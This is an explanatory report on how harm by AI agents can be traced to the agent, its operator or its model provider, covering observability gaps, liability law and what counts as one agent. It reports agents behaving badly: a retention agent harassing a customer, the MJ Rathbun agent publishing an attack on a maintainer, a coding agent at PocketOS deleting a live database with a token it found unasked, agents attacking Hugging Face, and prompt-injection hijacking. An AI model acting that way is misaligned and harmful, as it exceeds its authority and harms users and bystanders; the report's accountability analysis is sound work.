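# Identifying AI agents and their operators to attribute harm

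## Why harm by an AI agent is hard to trace

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions in the world, such as sending messages or making purchases, with little step-by-step direction. When an agent causes harm, attribution means linking the harmful act to the agent that did it and to a person or company that can answer for it. This is like tracing a hit-and-run driver, except that an agent has no body and can exist in as many identical copies as someone is willing to pay for.

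AI agents are already ordinary commercial products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents on the market at the end of 2025, ranging from chat assistants that operate a web browser to business software that starts work whenever an email arrives. Definitions of "agent" vary, and the index does not adopt one. To be included, a system had to work with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps, handle loosely worded tasks, and change something outside the conversation with its user.

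### The parties behind one message

Suppose a retailer wants fewer customers to cancel their subscriptions. It writes instructions for a customer-retention agent, connects the agent to its customer records and a messaging account, and runs 200 copies at once, each with its own list of customers. One copy starts sending a woman who wants to cancel several messages an hour, each more reproachful than the last, although nobody at the retailer asked for this. The other 199 copies work as intended. The example adapts a case from *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), in which guilt-laden messages reduce cancellations and an agent told to reduce them escalates into harassment.

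Each of those messages takes the same route. The retailer's software combines the standing instructions, the customer's record and the conversation so far, and sends them over the internet to a company that runs an AI model. The model returns text, in this case a request to use a tool to send the customer a message with specific wording. The retailer's software carries out the request by passing the message to a messaging platform, which delivers it. When the customer replies, the software adds her reply to the conversation and repeats the process.

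The retailer is the operator, meaning the person or organisation that sets an agent running and controls its instructions, tools and accounts. The model provider is the company that serves the model to the retailer and keeps records of the retailer's calls to it. The developer is the company that trained the model. OpenAI and Anthropic fill both roles for their own models, but firms such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI serve models that other companies trained. Another company may supply the agent software. HubSpot, for instance, sells a tool that lets a business make its own agents by filling in templates, and these agents run on OpenAI's models.

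The industry has no settled names for these parties. Anthropic calls businesses that build on its models "operators", while OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls them "developers". Chocron and colleagues call the provider a "vendor".

"Agent" is also ambiguous, because it can mean one running copy or the design that all the copies share. An instance is one running copy, with its own user and history of interaction. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives a single chat session as the standard case. A system version is a particular model together with the instructions, tools and software around it. The retailer has one system version and 200 instances. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, which documents a service that runs agents for operators, uses "agent" for the version and "session" for a running instance. An operator defines the agent once and then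 launches sessions using its ID. All 200 copies share that ID, so the customer can't use it to identify which of them wrote to her.

Instances of one version can behave very differently. Chan and colleagues list three causes: what users tell them, malfunction, and hijacking by an attacker. The customer can't tell what made the retailer's copy go wrong. Something odd in their long exchange might have affected it, or an outsider might have hidden an instruction in a message to it. It's also possible that all 200 copies have the same flaw and only one has so far met the conditions that trigger it.

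### What each party can see

Evidence of what happened exists, and there is plenty of it, but it sits with four different parties.

| Party | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The messages, their times, the sender's displayed name or number | Proof of who sent them, which copy wrote them, which model it ran on |
| Messaging platform | The sending account, the details given when someone opened it, network addresses, delivery records | The instructions, the model calls, which copy was using the account |
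| Retailer | The instructions, the customer records, the list of which copy handled whom, its accounts with both companies | The workings of the model, and any log it never bothered to keep |
| Model provider | The text that went into and came out of the model, the times, the session, the account that made the call | What the retailer's software then did with the text, and any complaint about it |

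Chocron and colleagues call this split the observability gap. An investigator working for the customer can watch what the agent does but can't see the account behind its model calls, while the provider can see the account but not what the agent does. To complain to the provider, the customer would first have to guess which provider it was, and that provider would have no efficient way to find the conversation among the vast number running at the same time. The platform could give her the name on the sending account, if it were willing, but that account might serve all 200 copies or belong to a marketing contractor. Only the retailer has the list that connects the account, the copy, the customer and the model calls.

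A retention message will name the retailer. If the message is honest, the name is a good lead, but it isn't proof, because anyone can type a company's name. Even true labels can mislead people. On Christmas Day 2025 the programmer Rob Pike received an unwanted email of thanks signed "Claude Opus 4.5", the name of an Anthropic model. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, saw several people blame Anthropic, which had no part in sending it. The operator was a nonprofit called Sage, whose AI Village project had given a group of agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness. The email named the project further down. Willison could reconstruct the episode almost minute by minute, including how the agent found Pike's address, because Sage publishes its agents' complete logs, which few retailers do.

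When an agent causes harm on a website, the site's owner has somewhat less to go on than the messaging platform, because visitors may not need an account. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 agents they studied had published, stable labels and network addresses that a site could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Twenty-one had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI.

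Existing identifiers, which Chan and colleagues reviewed, do not fill this gap either. A user account distinguishes one customer of an AI company from another, but lumps together everything that customer's agents do. An access token, the string of characters a program presents when it calls a service, usually identifies a user or device, and only within that service. A published description of a system applies to every copy of it. Watermarks, which are hidden marks in AI-generated content, show that AI made the content but carry no information about the particular system. Fairly simple processing can also remove or forge them, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

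The investigation therefore depends on the retailer, which has reasons not to help. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that everyone who uses agents risks liability and will therefore prefer, other things equal, that the agents' actions be hard to trace to them. This is true of careful operators as well as dishonest ones. The retailer may also control some of the evidence the provider holds. For example, Anthropic's managed service stores the full history of each session, but the operator can delete a session at any time.

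A case from February 2026 shows that even a capable victim can struggle to identify an agent's operator without the operator's help. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the Python plotting library matplotlib, turned down a code contribution from an agent using the name MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a long post attacking his character, as he recounted in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) and several sequels. Shambaugh used the agent's public record on the code-hosting site GitHub, and a method that a reader sent him, to establish that it had worked for 59 hours without a break and had published the attack 8 hours in. This was good evidence that a machine was at work, but it did not show who ran it. Shambaugh had to resort to asking readers of The Shamblog who ran such agents to check whether this one was theirs.

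The operator eventually came forward anonymously. They had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated machine and switched it between models from several providers, so that, as The Shamblog reports, no one company could see everything it was doing. Even after the confession, Shambaugh was not certain who was responsible for the attack. He put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote it without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was posing as an agent. He had no activity logs from the operator's machine, so he weighed clues such as spelling mistakes and the shape of apostrophes.

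Chocron and colleagues say that agents are no more anonymous by nature than people, and that investigators can follow a trail of platform records, payments and court orders to an operator when a case is worth the trouble. Even well-equipped companies may need luck, however. In the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, the victim and OpenAI, whose agent had done it, investigated separately until their inquiries met. Chocron and colleagues see volume as the main obstacle, because every incident needs its own investigation across several organisations and a single operator can run many agents at machine speed.

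Reports can arrive faster than an agency can process them, as has happened with the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Submissions to it rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. The US standards agency NIST processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and its backlog still grew. The comparison is loose, because cataloguing flaws is a different job from tracing offenders. But any investigator would give low priority to a few hundred reproachful messages sent to one customer, and most harm by agents will probably be about that size.

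### Four reasons to identify an agent

What counts as identifying the retailer's agent depends on what someone plans to do next. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, drew this lesson from a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. She argues that different problems call for very different information about an agent, and that for some of them "You may not even need to identify it." The retailer's case involves four jobs, and each may need a different identifier.

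The customer most urgently wants the messages to stop. Someone has to identify the running agent to a party that can shut it down, which doesn't require the retailer's legal name. The platform could block the sending account, but that would also block any well-behaved copies of the agent that share it. The provider could cut off the single session if it knew which one. In Shambaugh's case, there was no obvious party to shut the agent down because it ran on free software on somebody's own machine, and its operator left it running for six days after the attack.

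Finding out who is responsible for the agent is a separate task that requires the name of a person or company. If the retailer is responsible for all 200 copies, knowing which copy caused the harm helps little with this. An account with either the platform or the provider would be enough if it led to a registered business and an address.

Even with a company's name, the customer can recover compensation only if she can show that the messages came from that company's agent, and if the company has money and is within reach of a court. She needs records that outlast the copy of the agent that wrote the messages. Deterring future harm also depends on the cost falling on someone who could have acted differently. Flanagan regards liability as perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. The information she lists for this purpose goes beyond a name to include which entities took part,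 what authority each had, and what each did.

Copies of an agent can also share a fault. If the retailer's instructions reward any tactic that prevents a cancellation, stopping one copy leaves 199 others with the same instructions. An identifier for the system version helps here, much as serial numbers help a manufacturer recall a product. Sage took a similar approach after the Pike email when it changed the instructions for its agents as a group, telling them to send no more unsolicited email.

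The operator may not be able to fix the problem, however. Staufer and colleagues observe that an agent made with a tool like HubSpot's is a joint product. The business can't inspect the model's behaviour, and the toolmaker can't foresee every use. If the flaw is in the model, someone has to tell the provider or developer, and other retailers' agents may need the same fix. If an attacker hijacked one copy, only that copy's history will show it, so an identifier for the version won't help.

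A single identifier that anyone could read might specify an agent's copy, version, operator and user. Flanagan worries about what such an identifier would expose. For example, someone might ask an agent to book a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer knowing. If several services could connect that agent's activities to each other and to its user, they would learn things that none of them needed to sell a ticket.

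All four jobs are harder because software is easy to replace. The retailer can delete the offending copy and, within seconds, start an identical one with the same instructions, model and tools. If an authority had given the first copy a number and struck it off after the customer's complaint, the replacement would have a new number and a clean record, and it would do the same to the next customer who tried to leave. Arbel and colleagues say that starting a new instance of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or manufacturing a corporate one. It is therefore unclear whether giving each agent an identifier helps to hold anyone accountable.

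## Choosing whom to find: the agent, its operator or the model provider

Suppose the woman receiving the retailer's messages could learn only one of three things: which copy of the agent wrote them, which company ran it, or which company served the model. What anyone could do next would depend on which of these she learned.

If she knew which copy was harassing her, someone with access to it could halt it and retrieve its record. Halting it would bring quick relief, but the retailer could start another. Only the record shows what that copy had read, and what people had told it, before it began to harass her.

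Identifying the retailer leads to a party that can pay. The retailer is also the party that can change the instructions, the tools and the software's daily message limit, but it can't repair the model.

The model provider can suspend the retailer's account, search its own records for the conversation and, if it also developed the model, alter the model. A firm that only serves other companies' models can withdraw a faulty model or filter its output, but repairing it is up to the developer. Suspending the account would shut down all 200 copies, including the 199 that were working as intended, and might not stop a determined operator. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, could already switch between models from several providers.

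### Five causes of the same messages

The customer can't tell from the messages why the agent sent them, but the best party to find depends heavily on the reason. A common test in the economics of accident law is to ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, because making that party pay prevents the most harm for the money. Arbel and colleagues trace harm by AI agents to people who mean harm, people who are negligent in training, equipping or using an AI, and AIs that pursue bad goals despite everyone's best efforts. That list is slightly too short for the retailer's case, because an outsider may have hijacked the copy, and because carelessness by the retailer calls for a different search from a flaw in the model.

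| Cause | Who could have prevented it at least cost | Whom to find first | What goes wrong if someone finds only another party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious operator: the retailer told the agent to wear customers down | The retailer, by not doing it | The retailer | Halting the copy or closing the model account leaves the retailer free to start again |
| Careless instructions: the retailer rewarded every prevented cancellation and set no limits | The retailer, with a few lines of text and a cap on messages | The retailer | The provider can cut off the account but can't rewrite the instructions; halting one copy leaves 199 |
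| Hijacking: someone hid an order in text that the agent read | The attacker; among parties within easy reach, usually the retailer | The copy, for its record | The retailer pays, and the attacker moves on to another company's agents |
| Defect in the model: it turns to guilt and pressure under ordinary instructions | The developer, which can repair it once for everybody | The provider, which can confirm the model and compare other operators' agents | The retailer fixes its own agent while other companies' agents carry on |
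| A goal nobody gave: the copy pursued keeping the customer although its instructions were to accept a refusal | Unclear: the retailer by monitoring, the developer by training, or perhaps nobody at a reasonable price | The copy, to halt it and keep its record | The retailer pays but may have nothing obvious to fix |

A malicious retailer is the simplest case in principle, but such a retailer is often the hardest to identify because it has the most reason to hide. The model provider is useful here mainly because its account records can help identify the retailer. Blaming the provider instead would make sense if it had ignored warnings, or if an easy check on its side would have caught the instruction.

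Careless instructions are probably a much more common cause than malice, and the retailer can catch them with very little effort by reading a sample of the agent's messages before deploying 200 copies. The provider and the messaging platform cannot do this as easily because they don't know what the retailer wanted.

Hijacking works because the model receives the retailer's instructions and everyone else's words as one run of text, so it can mistake a stranger's sentence for an order from the retailer. An attacker plants such a sentence in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The retailer could have limited the damage without knowing anything about the attacker. If its messaging software had capped messages at two per customer per day, the cap would have held whatever the agent read. It would also have limited the harm from careless instructions, a defective model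 or a goal that nobody gave the agent, although the two daily messages might still have been nasty. So the operator is often the party that can most easily prevent harm it did not start, which is a good reason to look for it early.

A defect in the model is easy to mistake for the retailer's carelessness, because a single complaint about one retailer looks the same in both cases. The difference shows only when agents with unrelated operators and different instructions behave alike on the same model, and the provider is best placed to notice this. At least one US court has allowed a claim against a developer to proceed on this ground. In a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, the judge refused to dismiss the case and accepted that AI systems can count as products, as the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* reports. The ruling was preliminary and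 did not decide whether the product was defective.

A real accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, resembles the case in the last row of the table. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how, in April 2026, a coding agent made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hit a problem with its login credentials and set about fixing it unasked. The agent found an access token for PocketOS's cloud hosting in an unrelated file and used it to erase the storage that held the live database. Nobody gave the agent that goal. But the accident also happened because a token that could delete the database was left where the agent could find it, and a person could easily have fixed that beforehand. Many apparent cases of an agent with its own goal will probably also involve a mundane failure like this. The hard cases are those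 without one, in which even a careful retailer would not have prevented the harm.

An investigator has to choose whom to look for before knowing the cause, and so which row applies. It makes sense to preserve the copy's record first, because the operator can delete it and because it is the best evidence for telling the five causes apart. The investigator can then look for the operator, which in most rows could have prevented the harm most easily and which holds the list connecting copies to customers. It makes sense to go to the provider first when the operator is hiding or when similar complaints accumulate about one model.

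An identifier for each copy of an agent matters most when a copy has been hijacked or has acquired a goal of its own. When the harm comes from malice, careless instructions or a defective model, the identifier helps prove the case but hardly changes the remedy. Whatever the cause, the identifier is of little use unless it leads to a person or company.

### Thin identity

Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identity" for a link from an AI's action to a human principal, the person or organisation the AI acts for. They want the law to connect each action to the people most able to control it. Their model is the "Know Your Customer" rules in finance, which tie transactions to identifiable people so that investigators can detect fraud and money laundering. Regulators could also use this link before any harm occurs. If a state licensed companies to run agents in medicine or finance, a patient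 or investor would need a way to check that the agent they were dealing with was run by a licensed company.

A thin link to a person does not establish that the person was at fault; it only allows a court to consider the question. Investigators must still tell agents apart well enough to avoid blaming one operator for another's act. In the retailer's case, they don't need to distinguish between the 200 copies, because all of them lead to the same company. But confusing the retailer's agent with a contractor's or a competitor's would send the customer to the wrong defendant.

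The definition does not specify which humans to find. Arbel and colleagues refer to the people who "make and use" agents, which includes both the developer and the retailer. They also expect some people to hide behind many agents, much as others now hide behind subsidiaries of subsidiaries.

Many legal scholars think the law needs only thin identity, or something like it. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2015 that because the law does not treat AI systems as having rights or responsibilities, its key question is "how to allocate rights and duties among human beings" when those systems do good or harm. Ryan Calo saw little to gain from pretending that the robots of the time had anything like intent. On this view, the retailer's agent is legally no different from its mailing software. A court has to divide responsibility among the retailer, the developer and any attacker, and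 it treats the agent only as a source of evidence.

Arbel and colleagues answer with an analogy to employment, in which a Wal-Mart employee goes on a murderous rampage and the law can punish only Wal-Mart. The company should pay if a manager ordered the killing, if its policies encouraged it, or if better hiring or supervision would easily have prevented it. Often none of these is true, and only the employee could easily have prevented the murders. They say the same will hold for AI agents that make countless decisions nobody reviews, so they want legal consequences to reach the agents themselves. This would require thick identity, a way of dividing AI systems into lasting agents according to their goals.

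The analogy is convincing only for the last row of the table. In the other four rows, a person or company could have prevented the harm, and finding that party is enough as long as it can pay. Balkin's view fits most of the incidents so far, including the one at PocketOS. If agents start working for months with little supervision, more incidents will belong in the last row and his view will fit less well.

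### Roles under current law

Courts currently have to fit AI agents into older categories. In US agency law, an "agent" is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Under a strict reading, the retailer is not its AI agent's principal, and the customer would sue the retailer for its own carelessness in using a tool. A court might instead reason by analogy with employees, which could help the customer because an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer was not careless.

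The Restatement's rules, which Arbel and colleagues collect, make a principal liable for wrongs that it authorised or later approved, and for its own negligence in selecting, supervising or controlling the agent. An employer can also be liable without fault for an employee's wrongs, but not when the employee pursues an independent course of conduct that serves no purpose of the employer. For this reason, California's Supreme Court held in 1995 that a hospital was not vicariously liable for an employee's sexual assault. The retailer would struggle to use that exception, because a copy that harasses a customer to keep her subscription is serving the retailer's purpose. The retailer would have a better argument if an attacker had made the copy steal card numbers.

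In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, AB 316, became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), leaves every other defence in place, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, meaning their share of the blame.

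Those exceptions respond to a warning from the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about what an AI did. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), its analysis of an earlier draft, that defendants could still present relevant evidence. The California Legislature's *AB 316* shows that the Senate still amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify the point.

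AB 316 changes less in the retailer's case than its description suggests. It stops the retailer from blaming the agent, but the retailer can still argue that an attacker caused the harm, or that the model had a flaw no retailer could have foreseen and the developer should pay. The court needs the copy's record to test either argument. The customer still has to prove everything she had to prove before, including that the agent was the retailer's. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the committee that the bill did not make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove.

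The committee knew of no defendant who had won with the forbidden argument. Its example of a failed attempt is a case in British Columbia, where Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a bereavement discount that the airline then refused to honour. Air Canada told a tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 a German court likewise held Google liable for its AI search summaries, which the court treated as an expression of Google's own business. Both cases were about what an AI told people, and both companies ran the system on their own websites under their own names, so the victims did not have to search for anyone.

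No court appears to have applied AB 316 yet, but a larger test of the same idea began on 16 November 2026, when California sued OpenAI over the July intrusion into Hugging Face. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta says hundreds of agents running on experimental models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. He calls this "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. He says the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This claim addresses foreseeability, which AB 316 still allows defendants to contest.

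OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A public interest law nonprofit has brought a separate suit over the same attack (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). Neither case is likely to show how courts would divide blame between an operator and a model provider, because OpenAI developed and served the models and also ran the agents.

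At the federal level that division is unsettled. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that legal experts are unsure whether the fault lies with the company that built a model or the business that used it. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, sees a gap in current law, which might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. In such a case an investigator could establish thin identity perfectly and still have nobody to prosecute. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that the Federal Trade Commission considers companies responsible for their autonomous agents under consumer protection law, but he cautions that criminal hacking law may not reach as far.

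Stanciuc reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, while Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold them responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Other senators want civil and criminal liability for both makers and users, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Trahan's approach would spare a victim much of the search, since there are far fewer developers than operators. But it would also make the developer liable for harm caused by the retailer's missing message cap, which the developer can't see. The developer could respond by policing its customers or by raising its prices, which would make careful retailers pay for the harm others cause.

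The European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, assigns duties by role, and its term "provider" covers more than model providers. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A "deployer" is whoever uses a system under its own authority for a non-personal purpose. The retailer is clearly a deployer. If it built the agent from another company's model, it may also be the agent's provider, while that company is the provider of the model only.

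The Act's heavier duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Deployers of these systems must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, which would preserve the kind of record an investigator needs. The Act scheduled those duties for August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them. A customer-retention agent would probably not be high-risk, so the main duty would fall on the provider, which would have to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. The customer could complain to a regulator but would have to seek damages under national law or the EU's separate product liability directive.

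### When the operator is several companies

So far the retailer has written the instructions, chosen the tools and owned the accounts, but these roles can easily belong to different companies. Say the retailer hires a marketing firm, which builds the retention agent on a toolmaker's platform and sells it as a monthly service. The retailer supplies the customer list and sets the goal of reducing cancellations. The marketing firm writes the instructions and owns the messaging account. The toolmaker adds its own instructions, which the other two can't see, and holds the account with the model provider.

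Three companies now each fit part of the definition of an operator, and which one a search finds depends on where it starts. The messages carry the retailer's name, the messaging platform's records identify the marketing firm, and the model provider's records identify the toolmaker. Each result is correct, but a customer who stops after finding one company may be told that another is at fault. In California, AB 316 lets the company she found offer evidence of that.

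Several parties may also have been able to prevent the harm. If the retailer demanded an impossible cut in cancellations, it could have asked for less. If the marketing firm wrote that any tactic was acceptable, it could have deleted the line. If the toolmaker's platform offers no way to cap messages, the toolmaker could have added one for all its customers at once, probably more cheaply than any of them could build it. The EU's roles do not clearly separate these parties either, because a retailer that commissions an agent and runs it under its own name may be the provider of a system whose inner workings it has never seen.

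PocketOS was part of such a chain. It set the agent to work, but Cursor supplied the agent, Anthropic the model and a cloud company the token that allowed deletion. Brinsa expects responsibility to fall on the people who designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. These criteria are more useful to an investigator than the word "operator" because they separate the kinds of control. An investigator can also use them to predict some disputes, since a company that granted authority may have no access to the evidence.

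Regulators have disagreed about how far up such a chain to go. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission penalised Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that customers could use to generate fake reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the agency's chair, dissented, arguing that punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool stretched the agency's authority, as Zweifel-Keegan recalls. By that reasoning, the toolmaker in the retailer's chain has a stronger defence than the marketing firm. The argument is weaker where the toolmaker's own hidden instructions contributed to the harm.

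Chains can also form without any contract. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder who taps "Yes" when an app offers to speed up the internet connection. The app's agent, a Claude model, makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on a GPT model and works with a cluster of small Qwen agents, which consult a crowd-sourced mapping service. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The householder started all this but controlled almost none of it. A Claude agent that nobody claims appears in the logs, the Qwen agents no longer exist, and it would be naive to conclude from the name "Claude" that Anthropic ordered the intrusion. An investigator who wanted to trace the act to a person would first have to decide whether the original Claude and its seventeen copies were one agent or eighteen.

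## Deciding what counts as one agent

Whether the householder's Claude and its seventeen copies were one agent or eighteen depends on what "agent" means. The word could refer to at least seven things: the model's weights, the system version, the instance, a continuing deployment with its memory, the account or key it acts under, the persona it presents, or a group of AI processes that share goals.

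For each candidate, an investigator needs to know whether an outsider can observe it, whether it survives an update, what happens when someone copies it, whether it helps predict what the agent will do next, and whether it leads to a person or company that can answer for the harm. The retailer's 200 copies are easier to start with than the householder's network because one company runs them all.

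### The model, the version and the single conversation

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns one text into another. If the weights are the agent, Hao and Ho (2026) explain in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, then anything that runs exactly those numbers is the same agent, any change to them makes a new one, and the agent ends only when no copy remains. The retailer's 200 copies would then be the same agent as every other company's copies of that model, whether those book flights or draft contracts.

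Treating everything that runs the same weights as one agent is too coarse for most of an investigator's work. The customer can't observe the weights, and if she could, they would lead her to the developer, not the retailer. The weights are also a limited guide to behavior. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people who talk to a chatbot are not talking to the model. One of his reasons, according to Beckmann and Butlin (2026) in *Where is the Mind?*, is that the same model's behavior varies wildly with context. He also rejects the hardware, because servers in New York and Texas may process successive turns of one conversation, while a single chip can serve many conversations at once. The weights are the right unit when the model itself is defective, since every agent that runs them may then need the same repair.

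The system version adds the instructions, tools and surrounding software. It predicts behaviour better, because all 200 copies follow the retailer's badly written instructions, and it usually leads to whoever wrote them. Outsiders can't see it unless the operator labels it. It is also hard to decide when an update creates a new version. If every edit does, the retailer can escape a bad record by correcting a spelling mistake. If only large changes count, the flawed agent and the repaired one may have the same version number.

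*This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) mentions one possible solution, an account by Ferrario that treats AI systems as artefacts. On that account, a system remains the same one as long as people can trust it equally well in the same circumstances, whatever hardware it runs on. Correcting the spelling mistake would leave the retailer's version the same system, but removing a cap on messages would create a new one. This matches what a customer would care about, but somebody would have to measure trustworthiness after each edit, and retailers may edit their instructions every day.

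The instance is the smallest of the usual candidates for what counts as one agent. Chan and colleagues define it as an abstraction that corresponds to a context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) and an initial user. Two instances are causally independent unless they interact or affect something they share, such as the same user's bank account. Asking a chatbot to regenerate a response creates a new instance.

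Chan and colleagues wrote this definition mainly for digital assistants that respond to a user's directions, and it fits the retailer's agent less well. The agent contacts the customer, so the "initial user" could be either the customer or the retailer. If it is the retailer, all 200 instances have the same user and only their context windows distinguish them. The rule about regeneration also gives an odd result if the retailer's software asks for three drafts of each message and sends the pushiest. On a strict reading, three instances wrote drafts and only one reached the customer, even though the software's way of choosing among the drafts harmed her.

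The instance is the best unit for explaining a particular act, though, because its context window holds whatever it had read. Chan and colleagues suggest that people might someday want identifiers for part of an instance's life, such as a ten-minute stretch. These would be useful in a hijacking, where the instance might have behaved well for forty messages before it read the attacker's. The instance is less useful for predicting future behavior, since it may end within minutes, and investigators can trace it to the retailer only through somebody's records.

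### Agents with a past

Some agents last much longer than a context window. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, worked for more than two days and ran on several models. Counting each context window as a separate agent would split that episode among many agents, none of which carried out all of it. A single deployment continued throughout, consisting of one machine with its instructions, accounts and saved files, under one operator.

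People have long used memory to decide who is responsible for an action. John Locke, in the 1694 edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, imagined a prince's soul entering a cobbler's body and carrying the prince's memories with it. He thought the resulting person would be the prince, accountable only for the prince's actions. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) extended the idea beyond memory to overlapping chains of intentions, beliefs and character traits. Parfit called this psychological connection "Relation R" and held that it preserves what matters about survival, even if a machine destroys someone's body and builds an exact replica on Mars.

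Chalmers applies a similar idea to chatbots, arguing that people talk to a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversational memory, which can pass from one machine to another and, as Beckmann and Butlin explain, from one model to another. The forum essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart. Computers in several places keep track of the cart, but the shopper still has one cart and can rely on finding her things in it.

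The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks a chatbot creates only the illusion of a lasting conversational partner. He compares it to a medical practice where the patient sees a different doctor each time. Detailed notes help each new doctor, but they don't turn the doctors into one person. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* replies that each doctor brings much more than the notes, including a different brain and different recent experiences, while a language model has only its weights and the conversation.

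Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by looking at how models process text. As a model reads each token (a word or part of one), it stores numbers that encode its intermediate results, and it uses them when producing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 for each of 80 layers and 100 earlier positions), and each link carries 128 numbers. The model therefore passes more than the transcript from one step to the next. A different model that takes over the conversation gets only the transcript, so Beckmann and Butlin prefer to say that one individual ends and another begins when the model changes. They would divide MJ Rathbun wherever its operator switched models. Chalmers's view could treat it as one agent throughout, provided that the new model took over the old one's context.

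An investigator doesn't need to settle this dispute to look for the operator. Similarly, a patient harmed by a series of doctors can complain to the practice, and she will want the notes kept. The dispute matters more for predicting behavior, because a new model with the same notes may behave quite differently.

Copying makes it harder to decide what counts as one agent, and an operator can copy an AI agent quickly. Parfit considered a similar case, still hypothetical for people, in which one person divides into two, each with the original's memories and character. They can't both be the original, because he was one person and they are two. Parfit concluded that which of them is "really" him matters less than what each has inherited.

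Suppose the retailer duplicates the copy that has been harassing the customer, including its conversation history, and runs both. Asking which one committed the earlier harassment is pointless. If the fault came from the history, someone should stop both, and if the customer is due compensation, the retailer owes it only once. Arbel and colleagues point out that whoever copies an agent can copy only its weights, its weights and instructions, or the entire conversation so far as well. That choice determines which faults the new copy inherits. If the retailer copies only the weights and instructions, the new copy won't contain an order that an attacker hid in the conversation, but it will still contain a reckless instruction.

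Gradual replacement raises the opposite problem. In the Ship of Theseus puzzle, sailors replace a ship's planks one at a time until none of the original wood is left. Arbel and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on one Claude model and later gets new weights, revised instructions and a new conversational context. Psychological continuity allows for some change but doesn't specify how much. The law already treats a corporation as the same entity after every employee and shareholder has been replaced. It could likewise treat the retailer's deployment as continuous for liability, since the retailer ran it throughout. But once all of a deployment's parts have changed, its record may be of little use in predicting what it will do next week. A future customer would learn more from a dated list of the changes than from a ruling that it is still the same agent.

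### The account it uses and the character it shows

Outsiders can recognise an account or a cryptographic key more easily than any of these. A key is a secret number that software can use to sign its messages, and anyone with the matching public number can check that the signer held the secret. Both accounts and keys can outlast any number of updates, and either can lead to a responsible party if somebody checked who opened the account or registered the key.

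An account identifies whoever has the password, which could be any copy of the retailer's agent, the retailer's marketing firm or a thief. The account's history predicts behaviour only to the extent that the same people and software keep using it. A new customer can learn something about the retailer from an account with five years of satisfied customers, but the retailer could connect a completely different agent to that account at any time.

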